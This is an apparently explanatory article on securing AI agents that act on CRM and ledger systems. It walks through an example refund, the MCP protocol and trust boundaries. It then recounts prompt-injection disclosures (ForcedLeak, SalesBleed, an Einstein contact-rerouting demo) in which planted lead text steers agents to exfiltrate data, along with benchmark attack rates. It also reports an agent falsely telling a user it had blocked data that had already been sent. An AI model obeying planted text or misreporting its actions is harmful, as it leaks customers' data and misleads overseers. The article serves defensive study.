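# Security of AI agents that act on company ledgers and customer records

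## How a model's output becomes a change in a business system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out through tools. A tool is a function that another program offers to the agent, such as searching a mailbox or issuing a refund. Companies now connect agents to the systems where they keep customers' details and accounts. This exposes them to mistakes the model makes on its own and to mistakes that somebody outside the company steers it into. Securing such agents mostly means knowing which parts of the system can stop a bad action in either case. That depends on how the text a model produces leads to an action such as a refund.

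The backend is the business system that holds the data and carries out the action. One common kind is the customer relationship management (CRM) system, which holds customer records, including contact details, past orders and usually free-text notes from staff about phone calls. Another is the accounting system, which holds the ledger, the record of transactions. Accountants normally correct a ledger error by adding a new entry, so the wrong one stays on record. To connect to either system, a program must present a credential, which is a key, password or token that the backend accepts as proof of permission.

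A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot change a ledger or customer record by itself. The software around it makes the change. This software is called an agent harness, but definitions vary. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines the harness as the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, defines it as the layer of software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The wider definition is more useful for security because it includes the code that connects the model to tools and credentials. Companies often write that code themselves. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents serve real users, and 17 had built their own implementation instead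 of adopting a ready-made framework.

### A refund, step by step

Take an online shop whose customer writes in to complain of paying twice for order 118 and to ask for $40 back. A support agent handles the message. It has a tool that reads customer records, one that looks up payments in the ledger and one that issues refunds. (The shop is made up, but the mechanics are the usual ones.)

The harness first assembles the model's input from the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the customer's message. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of text. Credentials should stay out of that sequence, as OpenAI advises, because anything in the model's input can appear in its output.

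To read a customer's record, the model first outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, in this case "get customer" and the customer's email address. The call is only text until the harness recognises the format and passes the request to a second program, which queries the CRM system using a credential the shop issued to it. In this shop, the credential belongs to a service account, a login for software rather than a person, which can read every customer record. The CRM system therefore logs the query under the service account, and neither the customer nor the agent appears in that log unless somebody built the system to pass their identities along.

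The record comes back as data with labelled fields, and the harness adds it to the model's input as text. The record includes free-text notes, some of which the customer may have written. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction, and a notes field is one place it can appear.

**Looking up the payment.** Next the model calls "find payments" for order 118. A different program runs this call, using a credential that only permits reading the ledger. It returns two payments of $40, made a minute apart, each with its own identifier, so the customer is right. Nothing in the system required the model to check, though. If it had gone straight from the complaint to the refund, the harness would still have forwarded the refund call.

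**Issuing the refund.** The third call contains "refund, order 118, $40" and the identifier of the duplicate payment. Like the other two calls, it is a name and a few arguments, but the program that receives it holds a credential that can move money. The payment system accepts the credential and sends $40 back. The accounting system then posts a new ledger entry for the refund and leaves both original entries in place. These are the first changes to the shop's accounts. The payment system could determine from the valid credential and well-formed request that the caller was able to make this refund, but not whether anyone had authorised it.

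**Telling the customer.** Finally, the model writes a short message saying that the money is on its way. This is plain text again, and the harness delivers it through the shop's support channel. The message and the refund are separate outputs, so a model can write the message without having made the refund call, or make the call and then describe it wrongly. The conversation is therefore weak evidence of what happened, and anyone who wants to find out has to check the calls and the backend's records.

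### The Model Context Protocol

The harness in this example needs an agreed way to find out which tools exist and call them. The usual one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created, released in November 2024, and later donated to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. When the MCP team released the current version in July, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

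MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent, so here it is the harness or a large part of it. A server is a program that offers tools, like the ones in front of the shop's backends. The host runs one client per server to carry messages between them. When a client asks for the list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the tool's arguments. The harness shows these to the model. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call, the server runs it, and the result returns the same way. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically.

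Under the principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation history and each server gets only the context it needs. This helps keep the conversation confidential, but it also means that a refund server receives an order number and an amount without the complaint that led to them. The server can check that the payment exists, but it cannot tell from the call alone whether the customer asked for anything.

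The current version of the protocol is also stateless, meaning that it treats each request separately and does not link the refund to the ledger lookup before it. The only link is the payment identifier, which the model copied from the lookup result into the refund request. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, such identifiers confer no permission, and servers should check the caller's authorisation each time they receive one. If the shop's refund server skips that check, a wrongly copied identifier could cause it to refund a stranger's payment.

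The model also receives errors. Suppose the shop's refund tool rejects a call because the amount exceeds the original charge. The server reports this in an ordinary result, the harness passes it to the model, and the model can try again with a different amount. The protocol is designed to allow this because most such errors are innocent mistakes, such as a date in the wrong format. But explaining why a call was rejected also gives the model a hint about what the tool would accept.

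The specification requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls. It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny any call. The protocol leaves it entirely to the company to decide which refunds are permissible.

### Model, policy layer, backend

A tool call passes through three zones, and much of the debate about securing agents is about how far each zone can be relied on.

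The first zone is the model and everything in its input. This zone's output is treated as a proposal because text can steer the model, so the model's choice of tool, arguments and target "cannot be trusted on its own" (Shaw, 2026, *One Policy, Four Interception Points*).

The second zone is the policy layer, which checks a proposed call against the company's rules before the call runs. It can be a few lines of code in the harness that hold any refund above $100, or a separate service, called a governance gate, that every call has to pass. The shop above had neither, so its harness forwarded every call it received.

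A rule in the agent's instructions is awkward to classify because it reads like policy. In Anthropic's example, a harness might tell the model to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. If that rule exists only as text in the model's input, it belongs to the first zone, because it works only when the model follows it. It belongs to the second zone if code that inspects the call applies it.

The backend is the third zone. It does its own checks on whether the credential is valid, whether the payment exists, and whether the refund is larger than the charge. Many of these checks are older than agents.

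Trust boundaries separate the zones. At a trust boundary, data or requests must be checked because the receiving side does not trust the sender. Requests leaving the model cross one boundary, which is easier to guard because a tool call has a name and arguments that a program can compare with a rule. Data entering the model cross another, which is harder to guard because a customer's note has no fixed form and no schema separates a complaint from an instruction.

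### How this differs from a script and from an employee

A developer who automates refunds with ordinary code writes the steps in advance: fetch the record, find the payments, and if two of them match, refund one. The customer's message may supply an order number, but its wording doesn't determine which function runs next, so a reviewer can read the program beforehand and work out which calls it can make and in what order. With an agent, the company chooses the available tools in advance, but the model decides the sequence of calls as it runs. Anthropic bases its definition of an agent on this difference and describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is done or it needs a human.

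An employee also chooses what to do next, but works through a screen, under a personal login, and at human speed. Some of the company's rules may exist only in that screen, as a hidden or greyed-out button or a warning box. A tool call reaches the backend without going through the screen, so those rules don't apply to it unless someone rebuilds them in the policy layer or the backend.

OpenAI compares an employee, conventional software and an AI agent on a hypothetical invoice job. While processing invoices, each finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The employee recognises renewal as a new commitment and refers it to someone more senior. The conventional software stops because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing would help it finish the invoices, and so attempt the payment. Both the vendor and the amount may be within the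 agent's limits.

Companies often put the agent inside a script, so the contrast is less sharp in practice. Of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, 16 used predefined workflows. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always goes through coverage, medical necessity and risk in that order, and has freedom only within each step. In their survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in. The data are from April to November 2025, so they may well understate how much freedom companies give agents now.

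### How many companies let agents write

There seems to be no good direct count of companies whose agents can change production systems. The official American figures cover AI of every kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The share of US firms with agents that could change production systems in that period was presumably no higher, and probably well below that.

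The best evidence on how agents change systems comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study that classified 177,436 public MCP tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. However, downloads don't measure how often tools are called, and the data exclude private company tools. Software development also dominates the downloads, while servers for business management, finance and customer service together made up about 5%.

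For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own model to classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Customer service and finance each accounted for no more than a few percent of the calls. About 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible, a class that includes sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of these may not have been real.

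## How text in a customer record can redirect an agent

Salesforce, which sells one of the most widely used CRM systems, has a feature called Web-to-Lead. A company puts an enquiry form on its public website, and whatever a visitor types goes straight into the CRM system as a lead, the record of a possible customer. A salesperson can ignore nonsense in a lead, but if they ask an agent to process the lead, the visitor's words enter the model's input alongside the company's instructions, and the model may act on what the visitor wrote.

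A system's attack surface is every place where someone its owner doesn't trust can influence what it does. For a conventional CRM system, that mostly means login pages, network connections and forms that handle odd input badly. Connecting an agent adds every piece of text the agent might read.

### Where untrusted text comes in

The most obvious risk comes from records that outsiders can write to. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tickets, web pages and tool results as places where an agent can pick up somebody else's instructions. In a CRM system, it can also pick them up from leads and customers' emails. In accounting, suppliers write the description lines on invoices, and payers write the references on bank transfers. None of these people needs a login, and their text can sit unread for months before an agent reaches it.

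Tool descriptions are a less obvious way to redirect an agent. Whoever runs an MCP server writes its tool descriptions, and can therefore put text into the model's input before any customer does. This poses little risk to a company that wrote its own servers, but a company that connects to somebody else's server has to trust both the description it reviewed and any later version. Tool responses can carry malicious text even when the server's operator is honest, because a well-run CRM server accurately returns whatever a stranger typed into the record.

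Some agents also have stored memory, which holds notes they save in one session and read in later ones. If injected text gets into those notes, it can keep working after someone deletes the record it came from. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, presented attacks of this kind at the Black Hat security conference. According to Morgan, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents and Agentforce to Hijacking Attacks?*, they gave the attacker long-term access and control, and Zenity named Salesforce among the companies at risk. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research attacks on agents within ten days in July, including memory poisoning.

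### Injection, misuse and ordinary bugs

An attack through a planted record is usually called indirect prompt injection. *Notes from Underground*, a report by the email-security company Proofpoint, repeats the definitions of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. An injection is direct when the user's own input changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, and indirect when the text that changes it comes from an external source, such as a website or a file.

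Tenable, another security company, built a travel-booking agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and loaded it with made-up customers and card numbers. With a few simple prompts, Tenable's researchers obtained card details and cut the price of a holiday to $0. They gave the agent these prompts directly instead of planting text in a record, so a firm limit on what any customer can do through the agent would have prevented both results.

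The same instruction can be direct misuse or indirect injection, depending on how it reaches the agent. Suppose a customer of the online shop adds an instruction to the complaint about order 118. If the support agent acts on it during that conversation, this is direct misuse. If staff paste the complaint into the customer's notes and a manager's agent reads them a week later, it is indirect injection. The delayed version is usually worse because the manager's agent may have access to everything the manager can see.

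Under OWASP's definitions, injection can also happen by accident, without an attacker. An employee's note that a customer always gets a full refund could be a sensible instruction, an outdated one or a joke, and it may be in the same field as the customer's own words. It is hard to solve the problem by telling agents to ignore every instruction in a record, because some are meant for whoever handles the account.

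In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models don't separate commands from data in this way, so prompt injection has no equivalent fix.

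Published attacks on agents often need both injected text that makes the agent fetch the data and an ordinary flaw that lets the data out. A vendor can therefore fix the flaw completely without preventing the injection.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through any agent that has what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker places an instruction in the untrusted content that tells the agent to send private data out through the external channel. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft should fail.

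An agent can combine untrusted text, confidential data and a way to send messages even if each comes from a different tool, so tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. A tool for reading leads only brings text in. A tool for looking up accounts is fairly safe if only staff can influence the queries, and a tool for sending messages can't leak confidential data if the agent has no access to any. A company could have good reason to approve each tool separately and still end up with an agent that strangers can use to steal data.

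Sometimes a single product supplies all three capabilities. Willison's example is an MCP server for GitHub, a service where programmers store code. The server could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes. More often the capabilities come from different suppliers, and Willison objects to MCP because it encourages users to mix them. No supplier can then protect the user, because none controls the combination.

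The online shop has all three ingredients. Its agent reads customers' messages, its service account can see every customer record, and it writes back to the customer. If that customer is an attacker, the agent's ordinary reply can carry other customers' data to them. The shop can't stop the replies without giving up the support agent, so it would have to limit what the agent can read while it deals with one customer.

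The trifecta is a test for data theft, and an agent that passes it can still be unsafe in other ways. An attacker who wants to change a record or trigger a payment needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and has a tool that can write. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a demonstration by Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, on Salesforce Einstein, an AI assistant that can update contact details. Bargury planted harmless-looking cases in the CRM system. When a sales representative asked a routine question about the latest cases, the planted text caused the agent to reroute customers' contacts through the attacker's domain. An agent that issues refunds has the same weakness, even if it can't send messages outside the company.

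### ForcedLeak and SalesBleed

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work on its CRM data. On 28 July 2025 the Israeli start-up Noma Security reported a vulnerability in Agentforce that it named ForcedLeak. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how Noma's researchers submitted a Web-to-Lead form with instructions in the description field. The instructions had no effect until someone playing the part of an employee asked Agentforce an ordinary question about the new lead. The agent then answered the question and also followed the instructions in the form, looking up other CRM data and sending it to a server outside the company.

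The flaw could expose data including email addresses, sales pipeline information and historical records, according to SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise*. It affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

Salesforce already had a list of web addresses that it trusted to receive data, but the registration of one had lapsed, so anyone could have bought it. The company acknowledged Noma's report on 31 July and regained control of the address. On 8 September it began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce's output. Noma published its findings on 25 September. In a statement that Martin quotes, Salesforce said it had released patches to keep Agentforce's output from going to untrusted addresses, and called prompt injection a complex and evolving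 area.

A year later, Zenity disclosed SalesBleed, which started from the same form. The planted text again stayed in the CRM system until an employee asked the agent to process the lead. Zenity's demonstration took company names, deal sizes and email addresses, but the researchers said the attack could have taken anything the agent's record-search tool could reach (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). In a typical deployment, that includes accounts and contacts. The attack could reach only data the employee had permission to access (Antipov, 2026, *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*).

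This time the data got past the trusted-address check that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak, because the check handled some addresses wrongly. Agentforce could report to the employee that it had blocked the content when the data had already been sent. Two further weaknesses involved Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service. One provided another way to send the data out. The other let the agent post in staff discussions without confirmation and without showing clearly who had started the message, so an outsider could have used the company's agent to send phishing messages to its employees.

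Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026 and published them on 24 September. Poireault writes that Salesforce fixed the address check on 18 August. Antipov writes that this fix was confirmed on 19 August and that the repair of the whole chain was confirmed on 21 September. Risky actions in Slack now require the user's confirmation by default.

Between these two disclosures, in April 2026, Capsule Security showed that public forms could again lead to leaks of confidential data in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Salesforce said that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and had made human confirmation the default for actions by email, according to the news site Claw Times. Microsoft had patched Copilot Studio in January, but the patch did not fully stop data from leaking.

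### What the repairs left in place

The fixes Salesforce announced for Agentforce all concerned what the agent sends out. In 2025 the company restricted the addresses that could receive data. In 2026 it repaired that restriction and required a person to confirm emails and Slack messages before the agent sent them. These changes were worthwhile because blocking outgoing data prevents theft. In its 2025 alert, Salesforce described the address list as a layer of defence for use "after a successful prompt injection", which implies that the company expected some injections to succeed.

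The earlier steps of the attack remained possible, because strangers could still write to the lead, the model still received their text together with its instructions, and the agent could still search unrelated records. Antipov adds that the planted record stays in the system, so the text can take effect on any later request about that lead. Anyone who finds a new way to get data out can reuse the rest of the attack, which is roughly what happened with SalesBleed. Salesforce may have made its models harder to steer in the meantime without publicising it, but Zenity's injection still worked.

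Other vendors have followed the same pattern. Before either of these disclosures, Willison listed well over a dozen affected products and observed that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Zenity traces one technique for sending data out from a June 2023 demonstration on Microsoft's Bing, and considered it still relevant more than two years later. Aim Labs found a similar flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak and that more would follow in popular agents.

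A vendor can try to block the injected text instead. This was Microsoft's main response after researchers got a customer-service agent built in Copilot Studio to hand over complete Salesforce records (Mitchell, 2025, *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*). In *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, Zenity's own account of the attack, Sharbat (2025) doubts that this kind of filtering is enough. Willison has the same doubt about products sold as guardrails. An attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, so even a filter that catches 95% of attacks is a failure by the standards of web security.

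Limiting what the agent can reach would also help. If an agent that processes a lead can read only that lead, an attacker who succeeds with an injection can take little. Noma listed loose limits on the agent's queries among the causes of ForcedLeak, but in 2026 Zenity still described a typical deployment as letting the agent search accounts, contacts and more. Convenience probably explains much of this. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built in CRM systems often run on employees' credentials, which avoids the work of defining narrower permissions.

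### What criminals have done so far

Disclosures by the security companies Noma, Zenity and Capsule show what an attacker could have done. There seems to be no public evidence that criminals used ForcedLeak or SalesBleed against a real company.

Criminals also targeted Salesforce customers in the same period, but by other means. Microsoft describes a series of campaigns between mid-2025 and mid-2026 that used methods commonly associated with the criminal group ShinyHunters. The attackers deceived people over the phone, compromised suppliers and abused connections that customers had already approved between Salesforce and other software, none of which requires an agent. Proofpoint suspects that attackers have little reason to change their methods while targeting people works so well.

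In July 2026 Proofpoint described tools on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions for agents. An invitation can appear in the recipient's calendar automatically, so an agent may summarise it before the recipient has seen it. Proofpoint called the methods experimental and had not seen regular or large-scale use of hidden text in emails.

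The best numbers come from public web pages, because researchers can scan them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google used an archive of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is a relative increase, so it doesn't measure how common such pages are. The security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can make payments. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

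In March 2026, *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, reported live web pages designed to make agents carry out unauthorised transactions, destroy data or reveal confidential information. One was a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed reviewer. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found more such sites, with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

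These findings cover only attempts, since a scan can detect planted text but not whether an agent obeyed it. No count of attempts exists for CRM systems, because their records are private. A company can search its own leads for suspicious instructions, as Noma recommended after ForcedLeak, but a successful injection may look like any other permitted query in the log. The absence of known victims is some, but not strong, evidence that such thefts are rare.

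No new disclosure like SalesBleed seems to have appeared for another CRM, service-desk or finance product since September 2026. Two reports from this period describe real use of injected instructions, both for commercial purposes. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, November 2026) describes Haiou, a software bundle for removing restrictions from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Haiou also makes lasting changes to the agent's trusted instructions so that it advertises a third-party AI service. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud business sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions. The company did this to counter abuse of its services and says it will stop.

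## Whether the model can be trusted to enforce the rules

The simplest way to keep an agent within a company's rules is to write them into its instructions. The online shop could tell its support agent to refund only duplicate payments, and never more than $100. If the shop did nothing else, the model would be its trust boundary. The model would read text from strangers and decide how far to act on it, and no later check would compare its tool calls with the rules.

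The argument against this design has four premises:

1. The company's instructions and outsiders' data reach the model as the same kind of text.
2. Training lowers the rate at which injections succeed but has not brought it to zero.
3. An attacker can try many times.
4. The company cannot undo some of the agent's actions.

If all four premises hold, a company that relies on the model alone should expect to suffer an irreversible loss eventually. But each premise faces a serious objection, and the case for trusting models has become stronger over the past year.

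### Instructions and data in one stream

The first premise follows because the harness combines the model's input into a single sequence. The natural objection is that a model doesn't have to treat all text alike. Developers label each part by its source and train the model to rank the sources, so that the company's instructions outrank the user's and text from a tool has no authority of its own.

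This training seems to work to some extent. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found that attacks planted in an agent's surroundings, such as in an email, succeeded less often than attacks planted in tool descriptions or in skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads. They suggest that agents treat the surroundings as more external than tool descriptions or skills.

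A model's input all arrives in the same form, but models give some of it more weight than the rest. This ranking is only a learned tendency. A payment system that checks refunds against the original charge applies the same test to every request. A model has learned from examples to give a customer's note less weight, so it may respond differently to a note unlike those examples.

Even a perfect ranking would not fully protect an agent, because a record can mislead it without giving it an instruction. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 current models on simulations of ten business products, including Salesforce, Slack and the customer-support system Zendesk. In one task, the user asked for the status of a support ticket and told the agent to check two Slack channels first. Zendesk listed the ticket as solved, but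 planted Slack messages said it was open again. Sixteen of the models reported it as open, in 47 of 57 runs. In another task, a planted customer comment said the company had already approved a 20% credit, but the staff's record said the opposite. Neither planted text needs to contain an order the model could refuse, so the agent has to work out which record to believe, which for a credit depends on who is entitled to grant it.

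Customers are allowed to ask for things, so an agent can't ignore them. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five widely used models as customer-service agents in ten kinds of business, using 100 scripted messages meant to win concessions that the rules didn't allow. Airline support was the easiest to exploit. Two of the five models also graded the replies. The models had no tools, so the study measured what they promised, not what they paid out. It still shows that a rule about which sources to trust isn't enough, because the same customer can make a fair request and an unfair one in the same message.

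### What training has achieved so far

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Each scenario gave an agent a harmless task and one piece of outside material, such as an email or web page, part of which the participant could write. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded most often against agents that worked through tools, in fields such as online retail and finance, at a rate of 4.8%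 compared with 2.5% for coding agents.

The competition's rules favoured the attackers. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, knew exactly which action to aim for, and could see which tools the agent had already used. A stranger attacking through a web form would know almost none of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, not the frequency of real attacks.

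The 0.5% success rate, however, counts only attempts in which Opus 4.5 took the harmful action and its reply also met the concealment criteria. A company loses money on a refund to the wrong person even if the agent openly reports it, so the rate of harmful actions with or without concealment matters too. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the concealment criteria only 23.7% of the time. Dividing 0.5% by 23.7% suggests that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts.

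The models in the competition date from 2025, and newer ones resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. They found no significant link between a model's general capability and its resistance, and think the way a developer trains its models matters more. This supports the developers' claim that deliberate work on the problem makes models more resistant.

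Anthropic covered prompt injection in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report it published with the model in July 2026. According to The Decoder, browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced newer models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so its best current rates may be lower.

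OpenAI publishes separate rates for direct and indirect injection. The indirect failure rate, which is the one that matters for planted records, is far higher. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October results for the next version, GPT-6 Sol, which failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones.

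Google has published less information. For Gemini 3, it reported only relative improvements, according to VentureBeat. The best evidence on the current generation comes from *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by PromptArmor, which sells AI security. PromptArmor says that it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. This implies that other testers' attacks all failed, which is to Google's credit, but it also means that passing those tests did not ensure the model would resist new attacks.

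Part of the improvement comes from automating attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model trained to find weaknesses in OpenAI's other models so that the company can fix them before a wide release. OpenAI argues that its earlier methods for finding weaknesses could not keep up with its models, and that its latest models already score near the maximum on the common robustness tests.

Developers also add safeguards around the model, such as classifiers, separate models that look for signs of an attack. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Opus 4.8 on coding tasks, safeguards cut the success rate of single attack attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%. A company that waited for a perfect model would give up a large reduction in risk.

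The low attack success rates may understate the risk. Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets. They aren't, because attackers look for the cases that testers missed. GPT-Red also generated the attacks behind OpenAI's 0.05% figure. A model trained against one attacker may resist that attacker better than it resists others, so results from outside testers deserve more weight.

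Some of those results are much worse. Chen and colleagues built simulations of more than 50 systems, including Salesforce, PayPal and Gmail, and used a program to check whether each attack had changed something or leaked data. In May 2026 they reported that 55.7% of indirect attacks succeeded against agents built with Google's development kit. The most robust agent they tested, Anthropic's Claude Code, still failed in just over 25% of cases. In one Salesforce example, an agent wrongly concluded that its user had approved the release of confidential CRM data and sent the data to the attacker.

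These rates are so high partly because the attacks were preselected. An automated attacker refined each one against a stand-in agent, and people then reviewed it. Only a small share of ordinary attempts would be as good. Attacks worked less often through PayPal and online shops, where agents often ignored even obvious injections, than through email, calendars and messaging. This is somewhat reassuring for finance, but a support agent usually needs email or chat as well as the payment tool, so it is also exposed to attacks through those weaker systems.

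The evidence on the newest models supports the same conclusion. Every model that Sadon and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, followed planted text at least once. This happened in 266 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer. Violations of any kind occurred in 40% of the runs, and in 22% to 24% of runs for each of the four best models. Each task contained something meant to lead the agent astray, so these are not error rates for ordinary office work.

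A low violation rate can also mislead, because an agent that rarely does its job has fewer chances to do harm. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates, but it did the task correctly in only 30 of 123 runs, compared with 88 for GPT-6 Astra.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results from a public contest in late November 2026. Attackers broke all 24 models, succeeding in 0.3% of attempts against the hardest to break and 11.4% against the easiest. The contest doesn't seem to have been limited to injection, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the contest published in March.

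### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. All of *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the lowest rate in the competition, 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. With 500 attempts it is about 92%. A model with a tenth of that rate, 0.05%, would reach 39% after about 1,000 attempts. Better training therefore increases the number of attempts an attacker needs in proportion, which is valuable if each attempt takes significant time or money but not worth much if attempts take almost none.

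Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some targets are much harder than others. An attacker soon succeeds against the easy ones and then keeps failing against the rest, so the overall success rate rises quickly at first and then flattens. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt. VentureBeat gives a similar series for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, starting at 17.8%. The table compares the measured rates with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rates.

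| Model | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, without safeguards | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

With safeguards, the last figure falls to 57.1%. The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts and much too pessimistic for 100 or more.

The March competition shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 but broke it in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, about seven scenarios should have remained unbroken, but 24 did. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, so this comparison is rough. Still, Opus 4.5 seems to have been very hard to push into some actions, and it would be useful for a company to find out whether issuing refunds is one of them.

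Dependence can also help the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they came from, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found a text that works therefore has a better than 0.5% chance of success at the next company. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

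The best objection to this premise is that a stranger seldom gets hundreds of attempts. Participants in the competition saw at once how the agent responded, whereas someone who submits a lead to a CRM system usually sees no response. Hundreds of odd leads from one sender should also attract attention, and the company can limit how many it accepts. The 39% figure therefore may not apply to a single attacker targeting a single company. But an attacker can practise privately on the same commercial model and send only what worked. The attacker's test setup won't have the company's exact instructions or tools, so some of these attacks will fail on the real target.

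A company also faces more than one attacker. If the shop's agent reads 1,000 outside messages a day and one in 1,000 is a serious injection attempt, it faces 365 attempts a year. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the shop should expect about two successes a year, and the chance of at least one is about 84%. The 84% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which is more reasonable here than for one persistent attacker because they come from different people. The share of hostile messages is invented, and too little is known about attacks on CRM systems to say whether it is too high or too low.

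### Actions that a company can't take back

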